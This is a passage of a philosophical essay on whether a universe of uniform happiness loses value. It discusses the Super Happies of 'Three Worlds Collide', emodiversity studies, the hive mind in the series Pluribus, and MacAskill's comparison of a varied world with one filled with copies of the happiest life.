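Romantic trouble is harder still. A species could abolish unrequited love either by ensuring that everyone's love is returned or by making people stop minding when it isn't. The first would remove only bad luck, but the second would change love itself, because minding whether the other person loves you back is a large part of being in love. Sharing each other's thoughts might bring the Super Happies closer to the first, but the Lady doesn't say which they used.

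Grief isn't on the list, but her complaint is that human suffering hurts her people, and a human's grief would hurt them as much as a human's broken leg. A human who agreed to give up only the three items might soon be asked to give up more.

Whether an achievement would survive the loss of pain depends on the role pain plays in it. A climber who reaches the summit without frostbite has still reached it, so pain isn't essential to that achievement. Other achievements have pain as their subject. People who had never been jealous could still read *Othello*, but they might not understand why its characters behave as they do, and they would be unlikely to write another play like it. A third kind of achievement requires the possibility of failure, but failure doesn't have to hurt. For example, a proof with a gap in it fails even if the mathematician doesn't feel bad about it.

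The Super Happies seem to have plenty of the first and third kinds. The human crew estimates that their technology is two centuries ahead of humanity's. *Three Worlds Collide/Analysis*, a page on the fan wiki All The Tropes, argues that this undermines Yudkowsky's message. The usual objection to wireheading (directly stimulating the brain's pleasure centres) is that the person stops doing anything else, but the Super Happies have friends, make discoveries and are delighted to meet strangers.

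That is a good reply to anyone who pictures them lying in a stupor, but Yudkowsky made up their success. A commenter on *Three Worlds Decide* thought real creatures like them would die out within a few generations. The commenter argued that people get used to pleasures, and that this keeps their effort directed to wherever it is still needed. The objection works against a species whose pleasure never varies, but less well against one whose pleasure dips slightly when things go badly.

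When Akon is inclined to accept, he thinks humans would become less than human, though not much less, and would still have "art, and stories, and love". If he is right, the loss is real but too small for step 4, which requires a large one.

### Could something pleasant do the same job?

Akon argues that because the Super Happies hurt when others hurt, they too must believe that pain is sometimes better than pleasure. He asks whether they would feel less like the people they want to be if they lost that pain. The Lady says he has misunderstood them. They kept sympathetic pain because leaving it alone was simpler, and a painless urge to help would serve them just as well.

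She thinks, then, that sympathy exists to help others and that the pain is a side effect. Many humans would disagree. They would want a friend to feel sorry for them as well as help, and might find it chilling if the friend arranged a funeral well but was cheerful throughout.

A commenter on *The Super Happy People* thought that Akon had missed a better argument. The Lady's people leave their own sympathy unedited because editing it would be complicated and they would prefer to try other things first. Humans could say the same about pain. They don't know how to remove it without damaging other things they value, and the Lady's bafflement suggests that she doesn't know either. This is a strong reason to refuse the bargain then, but it weakens as knowledge improves, and it doesn't support the claim that a painless species is missing something.

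The British philosopher David Pearce has the most developed reply to that claim. In *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995), he argues that biotechnology should eventually abolish suffering in all sentient life. He proposes replacing it with gradients of wellbeing rather than uniform bliss. People would still feel better at some times than at others, but even the worst times would be pleasant.

Suppose someone's feelings run from −5, when she burns her hand, to +5, when she falls in love, with zero as neutral. Adding six to every feeling makes the burn +1 and falling in love +11. The order of her feelings and the gaps between them stay the same. She still pulls her hand off the stove, because almost anything else feels better than keeping it there. If pain guides people only by being worse than the alternatives, her new feelings will guide her equally well.

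Pearce's proposal addresses the worry that happy creatures would be aimless or careless. It doesn't by itself address the worry about variety, because their feelings could differ in how pleasant they are and in no other way. Jealousy, dread and homesickness may be about equally unpleasant, yet they feel different. Preserving that kind of difference would require a pleasant counterpart for each painful emotion, or new emotions to replace them. Pearce expects many new ones, including love and awe more intense than anything people feel now. The Super Happies' untranslatable emotion is a fictional example of what he hopes for.

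The opposing view is that some emotions have no painless substitute because pain is part of what they are. Awe, longing and grief are often given as examples, though some are better examples than others. Awe can be frightening, but it can also be wholly pleasant, so it would probably survive the loss of painful emotions. Longing requires a person to lack something they want, which can be pleasant if they expect to get it. The Super Happies must have kept some longing, because they were so heartbroken by what they found.

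Grief is the best example. A widow who felt +1 at her husband's funeral, when she could have felt +11, would be doing badly by her own standards, and she might behave much as widows do now. But she would still find the funeral mildly pleasant. Anyone who thinks a death deserves sorrow will say she has failed to respond to what happened, even if the new feeling guides her behaviour as well as grief did.

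Even so, hardly anyone would arrange a death so that the survivors could grieve. If grief is valuable because it fits a loss, people have no use for it where there are no losses. The ability to grieve when a loss occurs still seems worth keeping. The Super Happies' sympathy works this way, since it hurts only when they meet someone who isn't well. It would be hard to call a universe impoverished if its people could mourn but never had occasion to, and easier if people still died but nobody could mourn them.

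One reader of *Three Worlds Decide* suggested a compromise: humans would be born with pain switched off and could switch it on as adults. This would answer the Lady's point that children never agreed to suffer for someone else's philosophy. It would also show how many people wanted painful feelings enough to make some effort to have them.

### Evidence from humans

Psychologists have tried to find out whether a wider range of emotions is good for people. Quoidbach, Gruber and colleagues, in *Emodiversity and the Emotional Ecosystem* (2014), borrowed a measure that ecologists use for the variety of species in a habitat. It is called the Shannon index:

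H = −Σ p ln p

Each p is one emotion's share of all the emotion a person reports, and ln is the natural logarithm. H is the sum of each share multiplied by its logarithm, with the sign reversed. If a person feels eight emotions equally often, each share is 1/8 and H is 2.08, compared with 1.39 for four equally frequent emotions.

The index depends on how evenly people feel their emotions as well as on how many they have. Suppose a human has a full repertoire of eight emotions, but contentment takes up 65 per cent of the total and the other seven take up 5 per cent each. Her H is 1.33, lower than that of a Super Happy who divides her time equally between four pleasures. The index also doesn't measure whether emotions are pleasant, so eight equally common kinds of misery score 2.08.

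Quoidbach and colleagues surveyed more than 37,000 people in two studies. People who felt a wider variety of emotions, or had higher "emodiversity", tended to have less depression and fewer visits to the doctor, even after the researchers controlled for average levels of positive and negative emotion, age, gender and personality. Both studies were cross-sectional, comparing different people at one time, so they can't show whether variety protects health or whether illness narrows what people feel, as depression often does.

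In *Emodiversity: Robust Predictor of Outcomes or Statistical Artifact?* (2017), Brown and Coyne reanalysed both studies and doubted that there was any effect to explain. They questioned the use of Shannon's formula and attributed one result to the lack of a proper hierarchical regression, which adds predictors in stages to see what each contributes. They attributed the other to suppression, in which a predictor looks important only because a related one is in the same equation. Suppression is plausible here because researchers calculate emodiversity from the same answers as average emotion. When applied to questionnaires, the formula also gives the same score to someone who feels each of the eight emotions rarely and someone who feels each of them constantly. Quoidbach and colleagues defended their findings in a 2018 reply, but the dispute is a good reason not to rely much on the original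 result.

In a smaller study, *Emodiversity and Biomarkers of Inflammation* (2018), Ong, Benson and colleagues had 175 adults aged 40 to 65 keep a daily diary for thirty days, and measured signs of inflammation in their blood. People with more varied positive emotions had less inflammation. Neither the variety of negative emotions nor overall variety showed a significant link. One study of this size can't settle much, but if the pattern held, the Super Happies could get all of this benefit from a wide range of pleasures.

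In *A Psychologically Rich Life* (2022), Oishi and Westgate argue that a life can be good because it is full of varied, interesting experiences that change how a person sees things, even if it is not especially happy or meaningful. Some of those experiences may be unpleasant. For an earlier study, *Happiness, Meaning, and Psychological Richness* (2020), Oishi and colleagues asked people in nine countries to choose between a happy life, a meaningful one and a psychologically rich one. Most popular was the happy life, while between about 7 and 17 per cent chose the psychologically rich one, depending on the country.

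The same researchers asked 1,611 Americans and 680 Koreans what they most regretted, and how their lives would have differed if they could undo it. About 28 per cent of the Americans and 35 per cent of the Koreans said their lives would have been richer, rather than happier or more meaningful. So a minority of people put richness first, and a larger share feel its absence when they look back. The answers still don't show that people want pain. Someone who regrets not having lived abroad probably misses the years in another country more than the homesickness.

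### Other kinds of mind

Even a perfect study of humans couldn't settle whether the Super Happies are worse off for feeling only pleasure. If varied emotions keep people healthy, a species that redesigned itself could still find another way to stay healthy. A human who feels only a few emotions may be depressed, whereas a Super Happy who feels only pleasure is functioning normally. If the health findings are sound, they give people a reason to be careful about editing themselves, but they can't show that a mind is worse off without grief if it doesn't need what grief does for humans.

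The surveys have a similar limit, because they record the preferences of people who have only had human emotions. None of the respondents has felt untranslatable 2, so they can't say whether they would give up embarrassment to get it. If the Super Happies ran the same survey on their own species, presumably almost everyone would choose the happy life, but humans wouldn't take that as proof that they should stop grieving for their dead.

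## Pluribus: a contented hive mind that must spread

In *Pluribus*, Vince Gilligan's Apple TV series, nearly all of humanity becomes one contented mind that is compelled to spread. Its members, unlike the Super Happies, are no longer separate people. The mind remembers everything they knew, so it is harder to call impoverished than a civilisation that replays one video game.

The series began in November 2025. Astronomers detect a radio signal that encodes an RNA sequence, RNA being the molecule that carries the genes of many viruses. Researchers build the sequence and test it on rats, and the virus escapes when a rat bites someone. The infected immediately work together to infect everyone else, partly by spraying the virus from planes. More than 886 million people die in this event, which the characters call the Joining. The rest share a single consciousness and call themselves "we".

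Thirteen people are immune. One is Carol Sturka, who writes romantic fantasy novels in Albuquerque and loses her wife, Helen, in the Joining. The Others, as the immune call the collective, are extremely nice to her. They bring her whatever she asks for, including a live hand grenade. They can't lie, though they can decline to answer, and they won't kill any animal or plant. They also intend to make her one of them as soon as they learn how.

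Later episodes keep this premise and add to it. In the sixth, the Others explain that converting an immune person requires a virus made from that person's stem cells, and that they need consent to extract the cells. Carol refuses. In the ninth, she learns that they are taking the cells from eggs she froze years ago. The first season ended there, in December 2025. *Apple TV's Sci-fi Masterpiece Finally Starts Filming Season 2*, an article on ComicBook.com, estimates that the next season may not appear until August 2028.

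### Spreading without a plan

In the eighth episode, Carol learns that the signal came from Kepler-22b, a planet 640 light-years away, and that the Others plan to build a giant antenna to send the signal on to other worlds. The Ringer (2025) quotes a character who thinks the signal may have been repeating for as long as humans have existed. In TV Insider's *‘Pluribus’*, a feature on the finale, Gilligan suggests it may be a message in a bottle. Alison Tatlock, one of the writers, has said that the Others care most about their "biological imperative to survive and expand".

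In step 1, agents expand because resources help them get what they want. The Others don't need that reason. A chain letter spreads because it includes an instruction to copy it, whether or not its author is still alive, and a signal that makes its receivers build transmitters would spread the same way. The Others are also poor optimisers. They won't harvest crops, so they eat protein from human corpses, which doesn't maximise the planet's happiness. A monoculture could apparently spread without the reasoning in step 1 or the efficiency in step 2.

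It wouldn't spread as far, though. The signal does nothing unless somebody has a radio telescope, can build RNA and is careless with the result, so empty galaxies would stay empty. It probably also does nothing to creatures whose biology doesn't use RNA. The joined planets couldn't form one mind unless the link between them were faster than light, because a thought would otherwise take 640 years to travel from Earth to Kepler-22b. A galaxy converted by this signal would contain many hive minds of the same kind, each with the memories of its own world.

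### As good as Shakespeare

In the fourth episode, Carol asks Larry, one of the Others, how her Wycaro novels compare with Shakespeare. "Equally!" he answers, as The A.V. Club's *Carol asks the tough questions in a hilarious and heartbreaking Pluribus* recounts. He presumably means it, since the Others can't lie, although Rhea Seehorn, who plays Carol, calls them "lawyerly" in the TV Insider feature. Ready Steady Cut's *‘Pluribus’ Episode 4 Recap* (2025) describes Carol's prose as terrible and interprets Larry's answer as a report of what the books meant to lonely readers whose lives they had saved.

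A collective could reach this verdict without forgetting anything. Suppose a thousand people have read both authors. Half of them give Wycaro 9 out of 10 and Shakespeare 3, and the other half do the opposite. If the collective averages the scores, both authors get 6. If it goes by each author's warmest admirers, which seems closer to what Larry does, both get 9. None of the thousand thought the two were equal, but now everyone does. Going by the warmest admirers also means that all books that somebody once adored will tie.

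Larry can still report dissent. Carol makes him consult Helen's memories, and learns that Helen thought the Wycaro books "harmless" and never finished the unpublished novel that Carol cared about most. But Helen's opinion is now only a fact about Helen, and no longer leads anyone to put a book down.

This affects which books people will write, because those who are dissatisfied with existing books have a reason to try something else. The A.V. Club's reviewer notes that the Others don't seem to consume popular culture, and doubts that there will ever be another Wycaro novel. Carol does start one in the eighth episode, but she is immune and so isn't one of the Others.

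### What joining keeps and what it loses

Joining the hive mind leaves some kinds of variety intact and nearly eliminates others. Stored variety is the range of memories and skills that exist somewhere. Lived variety is the range of experiences people are having at one time. Variety of judgement is how much people disagree about what is true, good or worth doing.

The Others keep the variety stored in people's memories and share it among all members. They even have the memories of Helen, who died on the day of the Joining. Suppose three villagers each know ten songs, with none in common. Once they join, each knows all thirty. The village still has thirty songs, but the villagers' repertoires no longer differ. Joining therefore increases the variety within each member while removing most of the differences between members. Ecologists make a similar distinction between the variety of species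 within one habitat and the differences between habitats.

The Others can hold thirty songs in memory without anyone singing them. The finale opens in a Peruvian mountain village, where an immune young woman called Kusimayu has agreed to join. The villagers, all Others, sing to her in Quechua. They stop before her body hits the ground, then put out the fire and leave. TV Guide concludes that the songs, the clothes, the food and even the talking were an act for her benefit. Every song is still in memory, but the variety in how people live has fallen almost at once. The Others also sleep side by side in large halls, though their waking lives must differ somewhat, since one may be flying a plane while another mends a road.

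The Others also make limited use of their memories. To please Carol, they rebuild the diner where she began writing, which had burned down years before, and fly in her favourite waitress from Miami. Pajiba, an entertainment site, describes this side of their courtship as excavation rather than discovery. Like a seed bank, their memories could supply a great deal of new growth, but only if somebody wants to make something new with them.

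The Others show no disagreement. A post on the early episodes, SelfAwarePatterns' *Maybe we're already part of a hive mind*, argues that a real hive mind would be different. An ordinary animal's brain is full of impulses competing for control, and a collective would probably have the same contests on a larger scale and sometimes be indecisive. Better communication would settle some conflicts but not all, since a carnivore that understood its prey perfectly would still need to eat. If that is right, the Others' harmony is the scriptwriters' choice, and a hive mind with internal disagreements would be much less like a monoculture.

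### One subject or billions?

The series gives mixed evidence about how many minds remain. When Carol loses her temper with Zosia, the Other who keeps her company, joined people all over the world have seizures. But Zosia says the Others are aware of one another's experiences without truly feeling all of them at once. In The Hastings Center's *The Benign Zombies of Pluribus*, the bioethicist Jonathan Moreno wonders why the whole hive doesn't get drunk when one member does.

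Danaher and Petersen's *In Defence of the Hivemind Society* distinguishes two ways in which minds can merge. A group has rational unity to the extent that it shares beliefs, desires and intentions and so acts as one agent. It has phenomenological unity to the extent that its members have the same experiences, such as seeing or tasting the same thing. The Others seem to have nearly complete rational unity but much less phenomenological unity, which would mean that one agent makes all the decisions and billions of subjects feel the results.

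Jeff Sebo, a philosopher who works on the moral status of animals and artificial minds, offers another way to count. In *Artificial Sentience and the Ethics of Connected Minds*, a talk on joint work with Luke Roelofs, he distinguishes networked minds from combined minds. Networked minds pass mental states to each other directly, much as a person's experience passes into her own memory. The Hogan twins, whose brains are joined by a bridge of tissue, may be an example, since they report seeing through each other's eyes. Combined minds overlap, so a single mental state belongs to both.

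Sebo tentatively says that a single pleasure shared by two minds counts once, not twice. He adds that each mind may also take delight in having the pleasure, and that this delight counts separately. Connecting minds could therefore increase total happiness, or reduce it by using mental effort that would otherwise have gone into pleasure.

On the total view, the answer makes an enormous difference. In an invented example, eight billion people have an average wellbeing of 5 before the Joining. Afterwards, seven billion bodies remain, and each reports a wellbeing of 9.

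| Assumption | Total wellbeing |
|---|---|
| Before the Joining: 8 billion subjects at 5 | 40 billion |
| After: 7 billion separate subjects at 9 | 63 billion |
| After: 7 billion subjects, with half of each one's happiness in a single state common to all | about 31.5 billion |
| After: one subject at 9 | 9 |

On the total view, the Joining is an improvement if the hive contains billions of subjects, despite the deaths and whatever happened to variety. If the hive is a single subject, the Joining is nearly as bad as extinction, unless that one mind is billions of times happier than a person can be. Between these cases, the worlds before and after the Joining are equally good when about 37 per cent of each member's happiness is shared by the whole hive. These totals are for a single moment, so they leave out births and the years that the dead would have lived. Moreno asks how the hive is supposed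 to reproduce. If it doesn't, every total falls to zero within about a century.

An optimising agent that accepted the total view might therefore avoid merging its happy minds, provided that near-identical minds count separately. Monoculture and hive minds are different worries, since billions of separate people could all feel the same thing and a single mind could have a greatly varied inner life.

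There may also be no need to choose one number of subjects. Sebo borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's comparison of a self to a centre of gravity, which is a useful way to predict when a body will fall over, not an object inside it. An acrobat's arm has a centre of gravity, and so do the acrobat and the human pyramid she is standing in. Zosia and the collective could likewise both be subjects.

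If only one mind existed, goods that depend on other minds would also be lost. Žižek (2026) argues that the Others in *Pluribus* are terribly alone, a "mega-individual" that is happy to meet Carol because hers is one of the few minds outside it. He thinks they would be desperate if they converted her and the other immune people. The Others say they are happy, but even a single mind that never felt lonely couldn't be surprised by a friend or persuaded by a stranger.

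### The case for joining

Danaher and Petersen defend something close to what happens in the series, except that people would choose it. In the broad sense, a hivemind is a group whose members together form a further agent that matters morally. Couples, companies and research teams may already qualify. In the narrow sense, the members have dissolved into the collective, have no moral value of their own and can't be recovered. They think the two kinds differ only in degree. They concentrate on the narrow sense and imagine a collective that visits Earth and offers everyone the option of merging.

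Danaher and Petersen begin by arguing for an open mind. A European man in the late 1700s would probably have defended slavery and thought that women should have fewer rights than men. Moral views have changed so much that people should consider whether some of today's are mistaken too, including the belief that individuals matter most, which is fairly recent and strongest in the West. They accept that this is a reason to consider hiveminds, not a reason to want one. The argument is also hard to reconcile with a collective like the one in *Pluribus*, because slavery lost its defenders partly through a minority who disagreed with nearly everyone else, and the Others have no minorities.

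Their positive case has four parts:

- **Intimacy.** People want to know each other fully, and separate minds always leave a barrier. A critic may reply that intimacy needs two people. Danaher and Petersen answer that a partial merger would keep both, and that nothing in the ideal of closeness says where to stop.
- **Achievement.** Many problems are already too large for one person, and some scientific papers are beyond the full understanding of any single author. Finding a cure for cancer matters more than which individual finds it.
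- **Impartiality.** People favour themselves because they feel separate. The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote that he felt freer, and less shut up in himself, once he stopped believing that his identity was a deep fact. Much Buddhist thought takes a similar view.
- **Meaning.** Most theories of a meaningful life require satisfaction, or valuable results, or both, and a collective could have them. It could also outlive its members, as companies do.

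The Others do well on some of these. They are impartial, and Zosia tells another immune survivor that they love everyone the same. But the intimacy argument looks weaker in practice. Carol wants Zosia to love her in particular, and a mind that loves all people equally can't do that. Žižek makes the same point by quoting the English writer G. K. Chesterton, who said that love desires personality and therefore desires division.

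Danaher and Petersen answer several objections, including the philosopher Christine Korsgaard's argument that the individual is a practical necessity because each human body has to settle on one plan of action. They reply that this depends on present technology, and that some people, such as the philosopher Galen Strawson, claim to have little sense of a lasting self even now. Others will point to the misery that communist and nationalist regimes caused when they put the group first. Danaher and Petersen say that those regimes weren't trying to create a group mind, used force, and lacked the technology to overcome human separateness.

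The remaining objection is that nobody can validly agree to dissolve into a collective, just as nobody can validly agree to become a slave. They answer that slavery is terrible because the slave is still a person who wants freedom. Dissolving leaves no such person behind, so they think voluntary euthanasia is a better comparison. They would have people try moderate forms of merging first and let members withdraw for as long as there are still individuals who could. This answer applies only to complete mergers. If Zosia is still a subject in some degree, her situation may be more like slavery than euthanasia.

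The paper presents the hivemind as one desirable future among many, not as the best. A world with some hiveminds and many individuals would have more kinds of mind than a world with either alone. The Others rule out such a mix, so someone could accept every argument in the paper and still think the Joining made the world less varied.

### Consent and the world that follows

Most people in the series never agreed to join, and hundreds of millions died. That was wrong whatever one thinks of the result. We can judge the result separately by imagining that everyone had read an accurate description of joined life and volunteered, and that nobody had died. Anyone who would still regret the outcome objects to the resulting world rather than to how it came about.

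Kusimayu's story comes close to this case, because she chooses to join. In the A.V. Club's *Carol faces a chilling choice in Pluribus' occasionally sublime season finale*, Noel Murray describes how she collapses, gets up smiling and walks away from the baby goat she had been stroking, which bleats after her. Murray believes that the Others mean well and tell the truth as they know it, but still finds the scene chilling. He writes that a life of work and sleep, with no time for a novel or a television programme, is objectively bad even for the happiest being in the universe. Moreno also sees the loss in the outcome, a world with no war or racism but "no personal uniqueness".

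These reactions are more about how bad the resulting world is than about the lack of consent. Consent plays a larger part in the plot. Carol knows what the Others are and still goes travelling with Zosia for two weeks. When she finds out about the eggs, she turns against them and comes home with an atom bomb.

A few critics are a small sample, and Kusimayu's choice was less free than it looks. TheWrap's *‘Pluribus’ Ending Explained* recounts how two women who had already joined, probably her relatives, reassured her when she was nervous. Pajiba's writer thinks she expected to enter a community and did not know she was ending her own. The same writer mourns her people's songs and values. That grief is for something particular that has been lost. A planet whose inhabitants had always been joined would never have had such a village to lose, so a viewer could be heartbroken by the scene without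 thinking that such a planet was badly off.

Consent may also matter after people have joined. Danaher and Petersen allow that it might stop mattering once a merger is complete, but Sebo holds that minds owe each other respect as long as they remain separate to any degree. His example is a man who wants to stay sober during the day and drink at night. Sebo thinks the two selves should look for a compromise and use force only as a last resort. By that standard, the collective has duties to Zosia, and Carol shouldn't reverse the Joining without asking what the joined want.

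Zosia replies to Carol that the Others know what it is like to be Carol, but Carol has never been one of them. This resembles John Stuart Mill's test for comparing pleasures, which is to ask people who have experienced both, as billions of the Others have. But joining changes the person making the comparison as well as informing her. When Kusimayu joined, she stopped caring about the goat within a minute or so, though she had learned nothing about it that made it less worth stroking. Her opinion of joined life would come from the same changed mind.

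## A universe filled with copies of the happiest mind

A benevolent agent that accepted the total view, or almost any other standard axiology, would look for the life that goes best for the person living it and create as many copies of that life as its resources allowed. It could make the universe uniform this way without merging anyone's mind or taking away anyone's grief.

In the draft that Forethought published in April 2026, MacAskill tests this result with two imaginary worlds. In the first, Variety, everyone leads a very good life, and people differ enormously in their bodies, personalities, interests and achievements. Near-duplicates are so rare that a person who had one would stand out. The best lives are only modestly better than the worst. The second world, Homogeneity, has the same vast number of inhabitants, but each is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety and lives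 through the same history.

MacAskill thinks Variety is better, even though the inhabitants of Homogeneity are happier on average and perfectly equal. Agreeing with him means valuing variety enough to outweigh the loss of happiness, not just using it as a tie-breaker between equally happy worlds.

### Why the usual principles favour the copies

MacAskill shows that two widely accepted principles together imply that Homogeneity is better. According to the Pareto principle, one of two worlds with the same inhabitants is better if everyone is at least as well off in it as in the other and someone is better off. According to Anonymity, two worlds are equally good if they have the same number of people at each level of wellbeing, whoever those people are.

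Three people are enough to show how the proof works.

| World | Inhabitants and their wellbeing |
|---|---|
| Variety | Cellist 8, beekeeper 9, mathematician 10 |
| Raised Variety | Cellist 10, beekeeper 10, mathematician 10 |
| Homogeneity | Mathematician 10, mathematician 10, mathematician 10 |

1. Start with Variety. Raise the cellist and the beekeeper to 10 without changing what kind of life either of them leads. Two people gain and nobody loses, so by Pareto, Raised Variety is better than Variety.
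2. Replace the cellist and the beekeeper with copies of the mathematician. There are still three people at 10, so by Anonymity, Homogeneity is exactly as good as Raised Variety.
3. Homogeneity is therefore as good as a world that is better than Variety, so it is better than Variety too.

The proof works for any number of people. It doesn't add up their wellbeing, so it applies to those who care about average wellbeing or equality as much as to those who accept the total view.

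Someone who prefers Variety will probably object to step 2, where the cellist and the beekeeper disappear, and so reject Anonymity. But suppose the same three people exist in another world, where the cellist and the beekeeper grow up to live exactly as the mathematician does, with a wellbeing of 10. Pareto ranks that uniform world above Variety, even without Anonymity. MacAskill therefore rejects both principles as they stand and keeps versions that apply only when variety doesn't change.

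One can give up Anonymity without favouring particular people. Much of the principle's appeal is that it shouldn't matter whether the person at welfare level 10 is Anna or Boris, and one can accept that while thinking it matters whether the world contains any cellists. As MacAskill points out, the value of a world could still depend entirely on facts about the beings whose lives go well or badly in it.

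A commenter on Forethought's newsletter pointed out that, in this example, a life copied on its own may not be as good as the original. Suppose the mathematician is happily married to the cellist. Homogeneity has no cellist, so either the copies are deceived about their marriages or they know the truth and lead different, perhaps duller, lives. Anyone who thinks a good life needs real relationships should rate the copies below 10, and the commenter thinks this is why people prefer Variety. An agent that copied whole communities would avoid the problem.

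### A choice nobody has had to make

No society has faced a clear choice between these worlds, because people can't copy one another and, in MacAskill's view, institutions that tried to enforce uniformity have tended to make people worse off. He expects this to change if digital minds, which would run as computer programs, turn out to be possible. Engineers could then search for the design that produced the most wellbeing from a given amount of resources and run exact copies of it in enormous numbers.

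A very small advantage in efficiency could determine what the universe contains. Suppose the engineers find a thousand designs, and the best produces 1 unit of wellbeing per unit of electricity while the other 999 produce 0.999. An agent that divided its electricity equally among all the designs would lose slightly less than 0.1 per cent of the possible wellbeing. On the total view, even that small loss is a reason to run only the best design, in which case the other 999 kinds of mind would never exist.

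Another commenter on the newsletter asked why there couldn't be several very different ways of living that all scored highest. There could be, and if the engineers couldn't measure wellbeing to within a tenth of a per cent, many designs might be tied for practical purposes. But someone who accepts the total view has no reason to break a tie in favour of variety, and would run another copy if that took even slightly fewer resources than designing someone new.

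### The moment that never happens

MacAskill asks readers to imagine a moment of falling in love, or of sudden insight, so wonderful that they would give up years of ordinary happiness for it. The same resources could produce a very slightly better moment, so the world consists of that moment, relived almost without end, and the first never happens. This seems to him a tremendous loss.

His example is most persuasive for a single swap. If the better moment occurs a trillion times, replacing one occurrence with the omitted moment sacrifices almost no happiness. It is less clear how many swaps to make. If there are a trillion different moments within 0.1 per cent of the best, one could replace every repetition and lose at most 0.1 per cent of the happiness. If there are only a few dozen, most of the later swaps will sacrifice much more, so a reader who wanted the first swap might well reject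 the millionth.

A commenter on the Forethought post at the Effective Altruism Forum applied the example to torture. The commenter would choose the second-worst possible torture for ever over alternating between it and the worst, because the first involves less suffering, and saw nothing in favour of the alternation. So variety can't be good regardless of what varies. MacAskill doesn't have to claim that it is, since his principle concerns excellent lives. In his replies to comments on the Forethought draft, he leans weakly towards thinking that many kinds of torture are worse than one kind repeated. If variety makes good things better and bad things worse, the commenter is right, because the alternation adds both suffering and variety to something bad.

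### From one life to many

Suppose you are going to live for an extraordinarily long time and can have any experiences you like. You could relive the best one over and over, or have a wide range of wonderful ones. MacAskill expects most people to choose the range, even if they were guaranteed never to get bored.

He then argues that if variety is good within a life, it is probably good across lives too. The philosophers C. I. Lewis and R. M. Hare defended judging outcomes impartially by imagining living through all the lives in each outcome and asking which you would prefer. Anyone who did this for Homogeneity would imagine living the same life again and again. MacAskill claims only that our preference about our own lives should count for something, not that trade-offs between people must match those within a life.

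Richard Yetter Chappell's *Value Holism* (2011) offers further reasons to think that the value of a year depends on what else the life contains, so the parts of a life don't simply add up. Chappell thinks a person of 25 should prefer dying at 75 to a gamble with equal chances of living to 125 and dying at once. Both options offer fifty more years on average, but he thinks the gamble is worse because the second fifty years would matter less than the first, even if they were just as pleasant. On the other hand, someone with one year left might gain more than twenty times as much from twenty extra years as from one, if twenty were long enough to raise a family.

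Critics question both the preference and the step from one life to many. Another commenter on the Forum thought the guarantee against boredom was impossible to take seriously, because no human experience stays equally good for ever. People say they accept the guarantee, then imagine getting tired of the repetition anyway. This is probably partly right, and it is hard to see how anyone could check whether it affects their own reaction.

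The step to many lives has a different weakness. When I choose a varied life for myself, I live it and can look back on it, but nobody lives all the lives in Variety. People also don't want variety in everything. Parents don't wish to replace their child with a new one each year, so an agent that treated all of humanity as one long life would have to favour sameness in some respects. MacAskill suggests that, morally, we may all be living one life. Readers who already doubt that the boundaries between people matter may find this persuasive, but most people think those boundaries matter a great deal.

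### Originals and replicas

The original *David* seems more valuable than any of its replicas, and being the first to reach the South Pole seems a greater achievement than being the thousandth. MacAskill suggests that the same may be true of lives and experiences. A copy of a wonderful life would still be good, but the first would have special value because it brought something new into the world.

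The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Repetition and Value in an Infinite Universe*, asks whether judgements like this are only "market thinking". If there were a billion *Mona Lisas*, nobody would pay much for one, but that might only reflect our habit of judging a thing's value by its price, which depends on scarcity. The commenter who raised the torture example also didn't value novelty for its own sake. The commenter doesn't care whether a polar bear in the remote Arctic walks a route that no polar bear has walked before, if the walk is no better or worse for the bear.

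The examples also involve more than being first. Michelangelo had to work out what the *David* should look like, which his copyists didn't have to do. The first people to reach the South Pole had no one else's route to follow. Copies of a mind don't divide into originals and imitations. If the agent switched on a trillion identical minds at the same instant, each would make its discoveries with equal effort and none would be first. Anyone who still thinks the trillionth copy adds little must think that what matters is whether a kind of life exists at all, regardless of who lived it first. That is a possible view, but the South Pole example gives it little support.

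### Angels, stones and hens

The idea that variety can make a universe better is much older than digital minds. Thomas Aquinas held that although an angel is better than a stone, two angels aren't necessarily better than an angel and a stone. If an angel is worth 10 and a stone 1, adding up their values gives 20 for the two angels and 11 for the mixed pair. Aquinas thought this was the wrong way to judge a universe. In his view, God made many kinds of creature because no single kind could adequately represent divine goodness, and each supplied something that others lacked.

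Arthur Lovejoy, an American historian of ideas, traced a stronger version in *The Great Chain of Being* (1936). He called it the principle of plenitude, which holds that a perfectly good creator would create every possible kind of being. In Plato's *Timaeus*, the maker of the world says the world will be incomplete unless it contains mortal creatures as well as gods. Leibniz thought that repeating even an excellent thing would be a kind of poverty, and asked whether it would be reasonable to own a thousand well-bound copies of Virgil and nothing else.

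Lovejoy also showed that some eighteenth-century writers used the principle to excuse the world's evils, reasoning that a full universe must include weak and suffering creatures along with fortunate ones. MacAskill avoids this conclusion by asking only for a variety of excellent lives.

This history makes it hard to dismiss the preference for variety as the quirk of a few people who dislike hedonium. But Aquinas thought the purpose of variety was to represent the goodness of God. Someone who wants both the angel and the stone but doesn't believe in God has to find another purpose for variety or say that it doesn't have one.

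Chappell gives a secular version. He calls a view atomist if it values each part of the world on its own, and holist if the value of a part depends on what else exists. His diversity principle is holist because it says that things count for less the more alike they are. He leaves open which differences matter, though he thinks a difference in fundamental goals matters more than one in hair colour.

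If most hens in factory farms have nearly identical experiences, the principle implies that their total suffering is less bad than it seems, which Chappell finds surprising and somewhat disconcerting. He argues that torturing a billion ordinary people would still be worse than torturing one under the principle, because they have different memories and thoughts, so their experiences aren't duplicates. The principle would fully apply only to something like a farm of identical brains in vats, all living the same programmed life, and he thinks our intuitions about that are less clear.

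To test those intuitions, he asks you to imagine being a digital person who is about to be copied a hundred times. Ninety-five copies will have the same future, and the other five will each have a different one. He then asks whether you would rather improve the shared future or the five unusual ones. Choosing the five shows a strong commitment to the diversity principle.

To prefer the five different lives, you would have to think that they matter more than ninety-five identical ones, so each extra copy would have to count for very little. Even if identical copies counted only as the square root of their number, the ninety-five would count as about ten people, twice as many as the five. Many people who would rather live in a varied universe would probably hesitate to give copies even less weight than that.

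### Where the preference might come from

People who prefer Variety may be responding to the benefits that variety usually brings. Schwitzgebel's blog post *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (2026) describes a draft in which Olivia Bailey and Thi Nguyen defend moral diversity on these grounds. A society whose members care intensely about different things can work on curing cancer, help homeless people and protest against an unjust government all at once. It also benefits when a few people develop unusual moral ideas. Most will be mistaken, but an occasional one may be an advance, as early opposition to slavery was.

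None of this supports Variety, because the example fixes how well everyone's life goes. Any loneliness or stagnation from living among copies would already be included in people's wellbeing. The Forum commenter who distrusted the guarantee against boredom therefore accused the defenders of variety of counting its value twice, once in each person's happiness and again as a feature of the world.

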